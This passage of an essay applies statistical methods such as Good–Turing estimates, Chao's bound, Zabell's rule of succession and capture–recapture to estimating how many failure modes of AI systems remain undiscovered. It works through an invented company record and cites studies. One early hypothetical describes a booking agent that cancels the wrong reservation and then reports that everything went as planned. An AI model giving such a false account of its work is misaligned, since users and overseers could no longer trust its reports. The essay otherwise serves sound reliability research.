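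Both versions greatly overestimated the risk of a new bug, because most new behaviour in a program is harmless. On four programs with known bugs, the Good–Turing estimate was about 120 to 3,600 times too high, and the corrected estimate was about 40 to 350 times too high.

Every new item in a record of AI failures is a failure, but it may not be a serious one. The company's 1.8% is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next failure will be of a kind that is both new and serious. The true chance could be anywhere from zero to that limit.

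Linked failures are common in AI systems. Suppose a user asks an agent to change a hotel booking, and the agent misreads the date, cancels the wrong reservation, and then reports that everything went as planned. If all three modes are new to the company, one conversation has added three singletons. Suppose the company's 18 singletons came from only 11 of its 200,000 sessions. Then the expected number of new modes per session is 18/200,000, but the chance that a session reveals any new mode is 11/200,000, or about one in 18,000. At 10,000 sessions a day, the company should expect 0.9 new modes a day, but they will come in clusters, roughly every other day. Its evidence is also weaker than 18 singletons would suggest, because they came from only 11 independent discoveries. To correct for this, the company only has to record which session each report came from.

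### Testing the estimate on AI failures

All of these experiments used conventional software, so they don't show how accurate the estimate would be for AI systems. Li and colleagues use a per-session version of the discovery probability in their work on when to stop testing an AI system, but this doesn't test the estimates against later failures. The catalogues from Pitre and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and ErrorAtlas can't be used for such a test, because their sorting rules leave almost no singletons, which makes the estimate close to zero however the system behaves. When Lee and Böhme's count fell to zero by chance, they replaced it with one so that the result would not imply that nothing was left to find.

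A company that kept its singletons could check its estimate without much difficulty. It could make an estimate from the first half of its reports, then count how many reports in the second half belong to modes missing from the first. In the invented record, the first 500 reports would contain about 17 singletons, which gives an estimate of 3.5%. About 17 of the second 500 reports should then belong to new modes. These reports would cover about 12 modes, some of them reported more than once.

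In the invented record, the two numbers match because the order of the reports carries no information. In a real record, sorted into modes by people who could not see the dates, the numbers might differ. If 40 of the second 500 reports belonged to new modes, rather than 17, that would be strong evidence that the reports were not independent, or that the agent or the way people used it had changed.

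## How many kinds remain unseen

The company's discovery probability of 1.8% is the combined share of all the failure modes it has not seen. To estimate the number of modes from that share, the company would need to know how small each mode's share typically is, and the record contains little evidence about that.

### A small share can hold any number of modes

If one failure in a thousand comes from a group of exceptionally rare modes, the company's 1,000 reports would include about one failure from that group, whether it has 100 modes or a million. The mode behind that failure would almost certainly be a singleton. Any of the 18 singletons could be the only reported mode from such a group.

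Biologists who sequence microbes also have trouble estimating how many kinds remain unseen. Lladser, Gouet and Reeder (2011) point out in *Extrapolation of Urn Models via Poissonization* that a small fraction of an environment could contain a vast number of species, so the total number of species is highly uncertain. They propose instead predicting the fraction of the environment that belongs to unsampled species, which is the discovery probability.

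Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, explain that no sample is large enough to estimate the total number of kinds without some assumption about the rarest ones. Statisticians usually assume that no kind is rarer than some floor, say one in a million. They then need a sample of roughly a million divided by its natural logarithm, or about 72,000, multiplied by a factor that depends on the precision they want. Nothing about an AI agent justifies assuming such a floor, because a failure that needs one particular document, tool and customer to occur together can be as rare as that combination.

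### Chao's lower bound

A minimum is easier to get than a total. Anne Chao's formula, which Böhme used to estimate the number of paths in the image library, is:

unseen modes ≥ singletons² ÷ (2 × doubletons)

For the invented record this is 18² ÷ (2 × 9) = 18, so the company should expect at least 18 unseen modes and at least 78 in total.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose a mode produces λ reports on average in a record of this size. The chance that it produces none is *e*^(−λ), the chance of exactly one is λ*e*^(−λ), and the chance of exactly two is λ²*e*^(−λ)/2. If every rare mode had the same λ, there would be λ singletons for each unseen mode and λ/2 doubletons for each singleton. The company has half as many doubletons as singletons, so λ would be 1 and there would be as many unseen modes as singletons, which is 18. Each would cause about 0.1% of failures, for a total of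 1.8%, the same as the estimate from Turing's method.

Failure modes are not equally common. A mode that has appeared once is likely to be more common than one that hasn't appeared, since common modes are more likely to be recorded. The ratio of doubletons (modes seen twice) to singletons (modes seen once) measures how common the singletons are, so it overstates how common the unseen modes are. If the unseen modes are rarer than the formula assumes, there must be more of them to make up the same share of failures.

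The bound applies to average counts, but the counts in any one record vary by chance. With six doubletons instead of nine, the estimate would be 27, and with 12 it would be 13.5. How analysts sort failures into modes matters even more. The formula would give about four unseen modes after the senior analyst merged ten singletons into common modes, and 54 after his colleague split the most common mode into 40.

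Hajič and Moss (2025), in *Knowing when to stop*, used Chao's formula to estimate how many Gregorian chants are missing from the Cantus database, based on how many manuscripts each chant appears in. For the Divine Office, the daily round of prayer, 241 manuscripts contained 25,805 different chants. The formula estimated that at least 20,661 more were missing, which means the cataloguers had found at most 56% of the repertoire.

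Between 1993 and 2020, though, about 5% of the chants added to the database each year were new to it, and this share showed no sign of falling. If Office chants kept to that rate, another 413,000 records would include all of the estimated 20,661 unseen ones. That is fewer records than the 448,041 Office records the database already had. About 30,000 chant manuscripts survive, and the cataloguers had indexed a few hundred.

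If the repertoire is fixed and chants are found in random order, the expected share of new ones can only fall. A steady 5% might mean that there are so many rare chants that the share falls too slowly to notice, or that cataloguers kept moving to manuscripts from places with different music. Hajič and Moss acknowledge that they did not account for where the manuscripts came from.

### The next thousand reports

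Good and Toulmin's 1956 formula estimates a narrower quantity, the number of new modes that a given number of further reports will contain. A mode is new in the second thousand reports if it appears there but not in the first thousand. For a mode that averages λ reports per thousand, the chance of this is *e*^(−λ) × (1 − *e*^(−λ)). Expanding the second factor as a series turns this into the chance of exactly one report, minus the chance of exactly two, plus the chance of exactly three, and so on. Each mode's λ is unknown, but the numbers of modes reported exactly once, twice, three times and so on can be used to estimate these terms summed over all modes. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* gives this derivation.

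For the invented record, the forecast is 18 − 9 + 6 − 4 + 3 − 2 = 12 new modes. The 18 most common modes cancel out because nine of them appear an odd number of times and nine an even number. The forecast requires no assumption about how many modes exist and is right on average. Random variation in the counts typically produces an error of about eight modes, so the company should expect between four and 20.

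To forecast a different number of further reports, the formula multiplies the singletons by *t*, the doubletons by *t*², the modes seen three times by *t*³, and so on, where *t* is the number of future reports divided by the number of past ones. This works up to *t* = 1. Beyond that, the multipliers for frequently reported modes can become enormous. The company's most common mode has 300 reports, so its term in the sum is −*t*³⁰⁰. When *t* is 1, that term is −1, and another mode's term cancels it. If the company asks about the next 1,100 reports instead of the next 1,000, *t* is 1.1 and the term is about −2.6 trillion.

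Orlitsky and colleagues show that dropping all terms after a fixed cut-off leaves a large error for some distributions, wherever the cut-off is. The error tends to change sign as the cut-off moves, so averaging over many cut-offs cancels much of it. This averaging shrinks the later terms gradually. For 2,000 further reports, the unweighted terms are 36 − 36 + 48 − 64 and so on. The recommended weights for this case are 15/16, 11/16, 5/16 and 1/16, with zero after the fourth term, so the forecast is 33.75 − 24.75 + 15 − 4 = 20 new modes. The typical error from chance alone is now about 14.

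### How far any method can see

Orlitsky and colleagues also worked out how far ahead such forecasts can reach. They measure the error as a fraction of the largest possible number of new modes, which is one per future report. If a record of *n* reports is followed by *t* times as many new ones, the square of that fraction is at most about *n*^(−1/*t*) for their method, however the reports are distributed among modes. With 1,000 reports, this bound is 0.001 for doubling the record and 0.03 for tripling it. For a record ten times as long, it is 0.46, which is worse than the 0.25 guaranteed by guessing half the maximum.

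In the worst case, no method can reliably forecast new failure modes beyond a certain multiple of the existing record, and that multiple provably grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. A company with a million reports can therefore forecast only about twice as far ahead, relative to its record, as a company with a thousand.

This limit applies to methods that must work for every possible distribution of modes. Someone who knows the distribution's shape can forecast further, but the forecast then depends on the assumed shape.

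### Three growth laws

The curve of failure modes found as the record grows commonly takes one of three shapes. It can level off at a ceiling. It can grow logarithmically without limit, so that each doubling of the record adds the same number of modes. Or it can follow a power law, in which each doubling multiplies the number of modes by the same factor. Linguists call the power law Heaps' law when it describes the number of different words in a growing body of text.

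All three curves can fit the invented record. The levelling-off curve in the table is 80*n*/(*n* + 333), which has a ceiling of 80 modes. The logarithmic curve is 14 × ln(1 + *n*/14), the form that goes with Fisher's series for the butterflies. The power law is 60 × (*n*/1,000)^0.322.

| Reports | Levelling off | Logarithmic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
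| 2,000 | 69 | 70 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 77 | 92 | 126 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 124 | 264 |

Discovery slows under all three curves. At 1,000 reports, they imply discovery probabilities of 1.5%, 1.4% and 1.9%, all well inside the range that Turing's method allows. Their forecasts for 2,000 reports are within the error of the Good–Toulmin figure of 72. The numbers of singletons and doubletons don't clearly distinguish the curves either. The levelling-off curve predicts 15 and 11, the logarithmic curve 14 and 7, and the power law 19 and 7, while the company has 18 and 9. The company would probably need about ten times as many reports to tell the curves apart, and by then the answer would matter less, because the company would already have met the next few dozen modes.

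Chao's formula is particularly misleading under logarithmic growth. Singletons stay at about 14 and doubletons at about seven however long the record becomes, so the formula gives about 14 unseen modes after 1,000 reports and about 14 after a million. A reader could conclude at any point that the search was nearly over. These results are consistent with the formula giving a minimum, but a team that treats them as estimates will be too low every time.

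Williams's moths followed this pattern. With 40 in place of 14, the logarithmic rule gives 99, 184 and 239 species for his three sample sizes, and he counted about 90, 176 and 240. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes a similar result in software. Liyanage and other researchers ran fuzzers for long periods and found that the amount of code reached grew logarithmically.

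*New Species in the Old World* counts 125,854 European animal species named since 1758. The curve of named species over time has three segments, each steeper than the one before, and the data did not allow an estimate of the total number of species. New species become harder to find as more are known, but better techniques for collecting and distinguishing them have more than made up for this. By contrast, *Taxonomic efforts in deep sea hydrothermal vents are approaching total coverage* finds that the curve for species found only at deep-sea hydrothermal vents is nearing a ceiling, with about 12 new species described a year. A similar levelling off in AI failures might be real, but nobody could infer it from 1,000 reports alone.

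### The logarithmic postulate for AI failures

Arbuzov and colleagues postulate that, within one fixed use of an AI system, the number of distinct failure modes observed grows at most logarithmically, up to a ceiling. They write the limit as *A* + σ ln *T*, where *T* is the number of failures. A larger σ allows more new modes for the same increase in *T*.

They estimated σ from the final sizes of three existing catalogues by setting *A* to zero and dividing the number of categories by the logarithm of the number of failures. ErrorAtlas has 17 categories and, by their estimate, at least 10,000 failures, which gives a σ of about 1.85. A catalogue of programming errors gives 0.87 to 1.30, and a catalogue of mistakes in mathematical word problems, with about 300,000 failures, gives 1.2 to 1.6. They use 1.85 for planning and describe it as a single-point calibration.

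Each catalogue supplies only one data point, which any of the three growth laws can fit. The number of categories also depends partly on how people chose to sort the failures. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that a power law remains possible. They estimate its exponent at 0.24 to 0.32 for these catalogues, compared with about 0.5 for the vocabulary of ordinary text.

The practical advice depends heavily on the choice of law. Under a power law through ErrorAtlas's single point, with an exponent of 0.31, finding five more modes takes about 2.3 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 4.5 times as many. Under the logarithmic rule, the multiples are about 15 and 220. A developer who believes the logarithmic rule would sensibly stop looking for rare modes, while one who believes the power law might continue.

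Arbuzov and colleagues propose a test in which researchers would repeatedly draw samples of different sizes from the failures of one fixed deployment and plot the number of modes in each sample against its size. The curve from Pitre and colleagues has this form but cannot serve as the test, because they fixed their labels before sampling. For a fair test, somebody would have to sort the failures without capping the number of labels or discarding the rare ones. The test would also need a long record, since the three curves in the table barely differ before 2,000 reports.

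The postulate has not been tested on agents, long scientific projects or extended tool use. Arbuzov and colleagues name these as the settings where the number of failure modes may grow faster than logarithmically. A single failure in these settings can also do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat.

### Checking the estimators

Software testers have tried many formulas besides Chao's. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake et al., 2025) proposes a test of 12 of them. Nobody knows how much of a large real program a fuzzer could ever reach, so estimates for real programs can't be checked against a right answer. The plan is to generate 100 artificial programs of about 100,000 lines each, whose reachable part is known, and to fuzz each one 100 times for at least 24 hours. If the estimators work, the true figure should consistently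 fall inside their 90% confidence intervals.

The second check uses 32 real programs. Testers often group inputs into blocks of time, such as 15 minutes, and count the blocks in which each piece of code appears. The length of the block is arbitrary, so changing it to five minutes or an hour should leave the estimated total roughly the same. In 2024, Kuznetsov and other researchers ran a similar check on estimates of how many deliberately planted faults a set of tests could detect. They found the estimates unreliable because they changed with the choice of unit. The 2025 paper is a plan without results, and a search found none published since.

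Liyanage and colleagues also mention a simpler rule from earlier work, which is to stop when there are at least as many doubletons as singletons. The invented record has 18 singletons and nine doubletons, so the search would continue. Under logarithmic growth there are always about twice as many singletons as doubletons, so the search would never stop, which is reasonable when the number of kinds has no limit.

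Researchers have used unseen-species formulas to estimate what language models know, rather than how they fail. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to list theorems and diseases, up to 600,000 names per model. They checked the names against reference databases, merged duplicates, and used a smoothed Good–Toulmin formula to forecast how many different names would appear in 100 times as many answers. One version of Meta's Llama 3 produced 1,777 recognised diseases, and the formula forecast a total of 7,564.

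Some of the forecasts contradict one another. For the model Mistral 7B, the estimated total is 1,276 diseases of all kinds but 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body, which are a subset. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimate is 203 mathematical results of all kinds but 241 theorems, although every theorem is a mathematical result. A factor of 100 is also far beyond the range in which Orlitsky and colleagues could guarantee anything, since the logarithm of 600,000 is about 13.

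The way the formula works is another reason to distrust such totals. At a factor of 100, its forecast hardly changes with the number of future reports. With a cut-off of six terms, the smallest that Li, Xin and colleagues considered, it forecasts 48 further modes from the invented record over the next 100,000 reports and 49 over the next million. With a cut-off of four, the forecast for the next 100,000 reports would be 37. Because the forecast depends mostly on the cut-off, a developer who used the method to estimate the total number of failure modes would get a precise figure with little evidence to support it.

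### Are vulnerabilities unlimited?

If the number of failure modes is unlimited, the argument that slower discovery means fewer remain might seem to fail. Security researchers have long disputed whether software vulnerabilities are sparse, so that fixing one makes a system noticeably safer, or dense, so that fixing one makes almost no difference. In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) claim to resolve the dispute with a program that has infinitely many vulnerabilities.

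Their program, 622 lines long, starts with 11 classic security flaws. Each time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module with five more flaws, changing some numbers slightly, such as the size of a memory buffer. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* flaws, so the total has no upper limit. They argue that each flaw would qualify for its own entry in the CVE list, the security industry's catalogue of known vulnerabilities, because each module is a separate component that somebody could fix on its own.

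The proof is sound on its own definitions, but its result depends mostly on them. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the objection that all the memory-buffer flaws have the same root cause, and reply that the CVE rules also distinguish flaws by component. They add that a critic would have to disqualify all five types of flaw to defeat the result. However, a single repair deals with all five types, because deleting the part of the program that writes new modules stops every future flaw. If flaws are counted by the repairs they need, the program has its 11 original flaws plus one more, the part that writes new modules.

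The program also creates its vulnerabilities as it runs. The total after any number of runs is finite and known exactly, so the pool of flaws grows with use, and none of them existed undiscovered beforehand. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos answer the objection that deliberately generated flaws prove nothing about accidental ones by saying that their claim concerns only existence. They also concede that the counter in the actual code stops at about 10.7 billion vulnerabilities, and their infinite result assumes an idealised machine with unlimited memory.

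From this they conclude that the set of all software vulnerabilities is infinite. That is true of all the programs anybody could ever write, but the practical dispute is about particular systems in use, where the evidence is mixed. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite a study of 15 releases of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years, in which reports of vulnerabilities in the original code became significantly less frequent. They also cite a study of two web servers, Apache and Microsoft's IIS, in which discovery continued at a roughly constant rate. They note that attackers exploit fewer than 6% of published vulnerabilities.

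The discovery probability can be tiny even if the number of failure modes is unlimited. Suppose a system's most common failure mode causes half of its failures, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on forever. After 1,000 reports, infinitely many modes would always remain unseen, but on average they would account for only about 0.14% of future failures.

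## Whether past surprises are evidence about future ones

A company that estimates a 1.8% chance that its next failure will be of a new kind is assigning a probability to events that nobody there can describe. People usually assign probabilities by listing the possible outcomes, giving each one a chance and adjusting the chances as evidence comes in, but an unforeseen failure isn't on the list. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, distinguishes this from the case of an event that somebody had considered and judged impossible. A traveller who meets a giant panda in an unfamiliar country may never have had an opinion about whether pandas lived there, so he has no belief to revise.

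### Laplace's list and De Morgan's urn

The classical rule for predicting from a record is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened *n* times in *N* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2). With *t* possible outcomes, the chance of one that has occurred *n* times is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + *t*). The added 1 makes every outcome on the list equally likely at the start and leaves some chance for one that hasn't yet occurred.

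All of the probability goes to outcomes on the list. If the company lists only its 60 known failure modes, each mode seen once gets a chance of 2/1,060, and the chances of all 60 add up to one, leaving nothing for a 61st. The company could add modes that it can imagine but hasn't seen, but the chance that the next report shows one of them would then depend on how many it added. That chance is 40/1,100, or 3.6%, with 40 added modes and 940/2,000, or 47%, with 940.

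In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed adding one more slot to the list, for kinds not yet seen. Zabell shows that this rule is consistent by describing an urn that produces it. The urn starts with one black ball and one coloured ball for each known kind. After each draw, a coloured ball goes back with another of the same colour, and the black ball goes back with a ball of a new colour. A company that starts with no known modes has only the black ball. After 1,000 draws the urn holds 1,001 balls, so the chance of a new colour is 1/1,001. That is much too low for the invented record, because the urn would produce only seven or eight colours in 1,000 draws and the company has 60 modes.

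A heavier black ball solves the problem. If the black ball is as likely to be drawn as θ coloured balls together, the chance of a new colour after *n* draws is θ/(θ + *n*). When θ is about 14, the expected number of colours after 1,000 draws is 60, and the chance that the next report shows a new mode is 14/1,014, or 1.4%.

### Zabell's justification

De Morgan didn't justify his rule. Zabell does, using work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, and he needs two assumptions.

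Before seeing any reports, people cannot assign a probability to a failure they have not thought of, such as inventing a court citation, but they can judge how likely the second report is to show the same kind of failure as the first. Zabell therefore assigns probabilities to the ways in which reports can be grouped by kind, which mathematicians call partitions. He assumes that the probability of a partition depends only on how many kinds have one report, how many have two, and so on. With three reports, for example, a match between only the first two is as likely as a match between only the last two.

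The other assumption concerns how common the kinds are. Laplace's rule adds 1 to the count of each kind on a list of *t* kinds. Adding θ/*t* instead keeps the total added at θ however long the list is. With θ at 14, the 940 unseen modes on a list of 1,000 have a combined chance of 1.30%, compared with 1.38% for the unseen modes on a list of a million. As the list grows without limit, the figure approaches θ/(θ + *n*), which can be calculated without a list.

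Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, makes a similar point using the theory of choice. His decision maker can't have beliefs about particular objects she is unaware of, but she can have beliefs about whether the next object will be new.

Zabell's rule gives 1.4% for the invented record and Turing's method gives 1.8%. They differ because Zabell's rule uses θ, which depends only on the number of modes and the number of reports, while Turing's method uses the singletons. Under the second assumption, the company should have about 14 singletons. It has 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The typical error is about 0.2 percentage points for Zabell's rule and 0.6 for Turing's method, but the extra precision comes from the second assumption. The record with the most common mode split into 40 doesn't fit that assumption. Its 99 modes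 imply a θ of about 27 and about 26 singletons, but it has 43.

Under Zabell's rule, the chance of a new kind of failure falls by about half each time the number of reports doubles, whatever the reports contain. Because the rule always implies logarithmic growth in the number of modes, a company can't use it to show that discovery is slowing. Zabell mentions a similar model by the philosopher Theo Kuipers in which the chance of a new kind doesn't fall to zero.

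Kingman's more general theory also allows for one-off failures, which never recur. If these made up 1% of all failures, the discovery rate would never fall below one new kind per hundred reports. About ten of the company's 18 singletons would then be one-offs, and the company could not use its records to distinguish them from rare modes that will eventually recur.

### When the order of discovery matters

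Zabell's first assumption is a form of exchangeability. People treat a record as exchangeable if they consider every ordering of the same observations equally probable. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. For example, draws from De Morgan's urn are not independent, because drawing a red ball makes red more likely next time, but the groupings they produce are exchangeable.

A random sample of ordinary sessions is close to exchangeable if the agent and its users stay the same, but the record of a deliberate search usually isn't. Testers tend to find the easy modes first. This alone is not a problem, because common modes also tend to appear early when the order is random. It becomes a problem when testers spend the first month on obvious prompts and then stop using them, because the early reports are then mostly of easy modes and the later ones come from harder tests. An estimate from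 the whole record averages the two periods, so if the harder tests are turning up many unfamiliar failures, it will understate the chance that the next report shows a new mode.

In an adaptive search, finding one new failure mode often makes finding others more likely, so a month without new ones may mean only that nothing has recently suggested where to look. De Morgan's urn leaves this out, because drawing the black ball, which represents finding a new kind, doesn't add another black ball.

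Searchers also follow trends, so failures caused by a trick that circulates online for a few weeks will be much more common in the record than in later use.

These are reasons to expect trouble, but the AI studies with discovery data don't show how large the effects are. The curve from Pitre and colleagues can't show this because their random sampling removes any effect of order.

A company can check whether its own record is exchangeable by looking at the doubletons, the failure modes reported exactly twice. If it is, both reports of a doubleton should fall in the same half of the record about half the time, so a company with nine doubletons should expect four or five such cases. Eight or more would happen by chance only about one time in 50, and would suggest that reports of the same mode come in bursts.

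Li and colleagues' basic method requires independent sessions from a fixed distribution of tasks, but they extend it to testers who favour some tasks by a known amount. If testers choose legal tasks five times as often as customers do, a new failure on a legal task counts as one-fifth of a failure. A red team that follows its hunches can't make this correction, because it doesn't know how much more or less often it chooses each task than customers do. Li and colleagues also show that no method works if the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one session to the next, because past sessions then provide no information about the next one.

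### Reasoning from past unawareness

A history of surprises might still support a weaker conclusion, that somebody who has often overlooked things is probably overlooking something now.

The economists Grant and Quiggin (2009), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, study games in which players may be unaware of some possible moves. They prove that, under the standard logical definitions of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are propositions he is unaware of. In their model, a player's awareness can grow during the game, but he never considers the possibility that it will.

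"Inductive Reasoning about Unawareness" (Grant and Quiggin) argues that a sensible person can find support in experience for the idea that there are possibilities they are unaware of. A proposition is supported by "historical induction" if it has been true in the past and never false, and by "induction over individuals" if it is true of some people and false of none. An AI company has both kinds of evidence that its list of failure modes is incomplete if it has met unlisted failures every quarter and knows that other developers have overlooked failures in their own systems.

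The historical version is easy to meet. A search that finds nothing new doesn't show that there was nothing to find, so the company will rarely, if ever, have a quarter in which the proposition was clearly false. The definition also doesn't give a probability, since a proposition either meets it or doesn't.

Grant and Quiggin use it to justify a rule of thumb for avoiding actions when induction supports the claim that they will have unforeseen consequences. In their example of a speculative trade, players who follow the rule don't trade. *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) similarly interprets the precautionary principle in environmental policy as a guide for people who may face unpleasant surprises.

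If a company applied this rule to everything, it would never release a product. It has to judge which actions are unusually likely to bring surprises. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) treat it as a puzzle that people seem able to learn this even though each new possibility takes them by surprise. A developer might reasonably expect more surprises from an agent that has just gained access to customers' bank accounts than from a contract checker in its fifth year of use.

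The philosopher Kyle Stanford applied similar reasoning to science in a 2006 book. Scientists often accept a theory by elimination, because it explains the evidence better than any rival they have considered. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit the evidence of the time and were accepted later. For example, the evidence physicists had for Newton's theory in 1750 supported general relativity about equally well, but nobody had thought of general relativity yet. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking alternatives too.

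Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, sees this as a combination of two older arguments, that the same evidence can support several theories and that many successful theories have turned out to be false. A company that releases an agent because it has ruled out every failure on its list is also reasoning by elimination, so its argument has the same weakness.

### Which past cases to count

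Stanford's argument generalises from some historical episodes to past scientists, and then from them to scientists today. In *A Historically Informed Modus Ponens Against Scientific Realism*, Lyons calls the historical part of the argument "doubly inductive" and contends that the argument as it stands does not threaten the view that successful theories are approximately true.

Magnus (2010), in *Inductions, Red Herrings, and the Best Explanation for the Mixed Record*, defends Stanford's argument against Chakravartty's charge that it is a red herring, but thinks it justifies doubt about some theories and not about most of science. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, likewise hold that the argument's strength and reach vary.

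It is also unclear what counts as a past failure. Scientists have failed to think of countless theories, most of which don't matter. According to *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction*, no simple definition of a relevant theory makes Stanford's argument as strong as it first appears. A company faces the same problem when deciding whether a variant of an old AI failure counts as a surprise.

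The choice of cases can greatly change the answer. Suppose a company wants to know the chance that its next product will have a serious unforeseen failure in its first year. Laplace's rule works here because the product either will or won't have such a failure, even though nobody can describe the failure in advance. The company has launched eight products, and six had such a failure.

| Past products counted | Products | With a serious surprise | Chance for the next product |
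|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 6 | 70% |
| Those that only drafted text | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| Those that could act on customers' accounts | 5 | 5 | 86% |

If the new product drafts letters and also sends them, it is not obvious whether it belongs with the three or the five. The rule requires the new product to be exchangeable with the ones counted, but it doesn't determine which products meet that condition, so somebody has to judge.

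### Whether later searchers are better placed

Critics of this kind of induction can also argue that today's searchers are better than earlier ones. Dellsén's *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* argues that the chance that a theory has undiscovered rivals depends on how scientific communities are organised and how long the theory has been around. The argument rests on a probabilistic analysis of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

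Failing to find a fault is evidence that it doesn't exist, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has a certain type of hidden fault. If a search that would find the fault nine times out of ten finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If the search would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 47%. An empty result from a brief search by a few like-minded testers is therefore very weak evidence compared with one from a long search by many independent people.

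A defender of Stanford can reply that earlier scientists also had more colleagues and better instruments than their predecessors, and still missed important alternatives. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks improvement alone is enough, but it doesn't show that the chance of missing something has stayed the same, and Dellsén's factors give reasons to think it varies.

Developers can test the claim on themselves more easily than scientists can. At the start of each quarter, a developer's testers could list every failure mode they expect to see, and at the end they could calculate the share of reports that fit none of them. If that share falls over time while they search at least as hard and in at least as many places, they have some evidence that they are getting better at foreseeing failures.

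### That something remains, and how bad it is

A single unlisted way of garbling a table would be enough to show that unforeseen failures remain. Under Zabell's rule, the chance of a new kind of failure never reaches zero, however long the record. A developer learns little from knowing that some remain, because the same is true of nearly every complex system, including those that people use safely for years.

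To estimate the probability of the next surprise, the company needs either its reports or its products to be exchangeable. Zabell's rule gives a 1.4% chance that one more report shows a new failure mode of any kind. This doesn't conflict with the 86% chance, estimated from the product launches, that a product has at least one serious surprise in a year.

Neither calculation measures how much harm a surprise would do, beyond what the company has already decided to call "serious". In Zabell's theory a kind is just a set of matching reports. If the company swapped the names of a mode that misspells surnames and a mode that deletes databases, every probability would stay the same. Zabell can give a probability to kinds that nobody has described because his theory ignores what the kinds are, but this also removes any information about severity. The 1.4% is therefore no evidence for or against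 premise E, that the undiscovered modes are no more severe than the ones on file.

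## Estimating from the overlap between independent finders

Every estimate so far uses a single record of failures. If two teams search the same system separately, the number of failure modes that both find can also help estimate how many remain undiscovered. This method is called capture–recapture, and ecologists developed it to count animals.

### Frogs and failure modes

The security researcher Dan Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, illustrates the method with frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, puts a band on each and releases them. A week later she catches 62 frogs, and six of them have bands. If the banded frogs have mixed with the rest, bands should be about as common in the second catch as in the whole pond. The share is 6/62 in the catch and 41/*N* in the pond, where *N* is the total number of frogs, so:

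*N* ≈ first catch × second catch ÷ frogs caught both times = 41 × 62 ÷ 6 ≈ 424

This formula tends to overestimate the population when few animals are caught twice. With four banded frogs in the second catch, the estimate would be 636, and with eight it would be 318. These average 477, which is higher than the original estimate of 424. With no banded frogs, the formula would divide by zero. Geer recommends a corrected version that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result: (42 × 63 ÷ 7) − 1 = 377.

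Suppose that two red teams test the company's agent. Team A finds 40 failure modes and team B finds 30, with 15 in common. The simple formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 15 = 80 modes in total, and the corrected one gives about 78. The teams found 55 different modes between them, so about 25 remain.

The same figure follows from team A's detection rate. Team A found 15 of the 30 modes that team B found, or half. If it also found half of the modes that team B missed, then since it found 25 of those, there should be another 25 that neither team has found.

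The standard error of the corrected estimate is about ten modes, so the total could plausibly be between 57 and 99. The teams have found nearly all of the modes if the total is 57, but little more than half if it is 99.

### What the formula assumes

Geer lists four conditions for estimating a frog population by marking and recapturing frogs. Marking a frog must not change its behaviour, the marked frogs must mix with the others, every frog must be equally likely to be caught, and the population must not change between catches. Each condition has a counterpart for failure modes.

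The method assumes that no failure modes are added or removed between the two searches. If engineers repair 20 of team A's 40 modes before team B starts, 60 of the original 80 are left. If team B again finds three in eight, it finds about 22, and seven or eight of those are on team A's list. The formula then gives 120, twice the number that are left. A company that wants this estimate therefore has to delay repairs until both teams finish, which may be hard to justify for a dangerous failure.

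The estimate also depends on correctly identifying which modes both teams found. If an analyst wrongly treats three of the 15 shared modes as different failures, the overlap falls to 12 and the estimate rises to 100. If the analyst instead wrongly matches three pairs of distinct modes, the overlap rises to 18 and the estimate falls to 67. Premise A, that people count failure modes the same way throughout, must therefore hold across the two teams as well as over time.

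The teams must work independently. Team B will find more of team A's modes if it has read team A's report, and hardly any if a manager has told it to skip known problems. Managers often have good reasons to give that instruction, but it invalidates the estimate.

The last condition, that every mode has the same chance of being found, is stricter than the formula requires. Team A can be better than team B, since that only makes one count larger. Modes can also differ in difficulty, provided that the ones team A finds easy aren't also the ones team B finds easy, though in practice they usually are.

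### Easy modes and hard modes

Suppose the agent really has 200 failure modes. Fifty are easy to find, and each team has a 0.6 chance of finding each one. The other 150 are hard to find, with a chance of 0.05 each. On average, each team finds 30 easy modes and 7.5 hard ones, or 37.5 in all. The expected overlap is 50 × 0.6² = 18 easy modes and 150 × 0.05² ≈ 0.4 hard ones, or about 18.4. The estimate is 37.5 × 37.5 ÷ 18.4, or about 77.

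The teams found about 57 different modes, so the company would conclude that 20 remain, when the true number is 143. It couldn't detect the error from the results, because two teams that find 37 or 38 modes each and share 18 look much like the teams that found 40 and 30 and shared 15. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the easy modes, so the formula in effect estimates the number of easy modes plus a few hard ones.

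The formula can also overestimate the total. If 100 modes are easy for team A and hard for team B, and another 100 are easy for B and hard for A, each team could find 65 modes with only six in common. The formula would then estimate 704 modes when there are 200.

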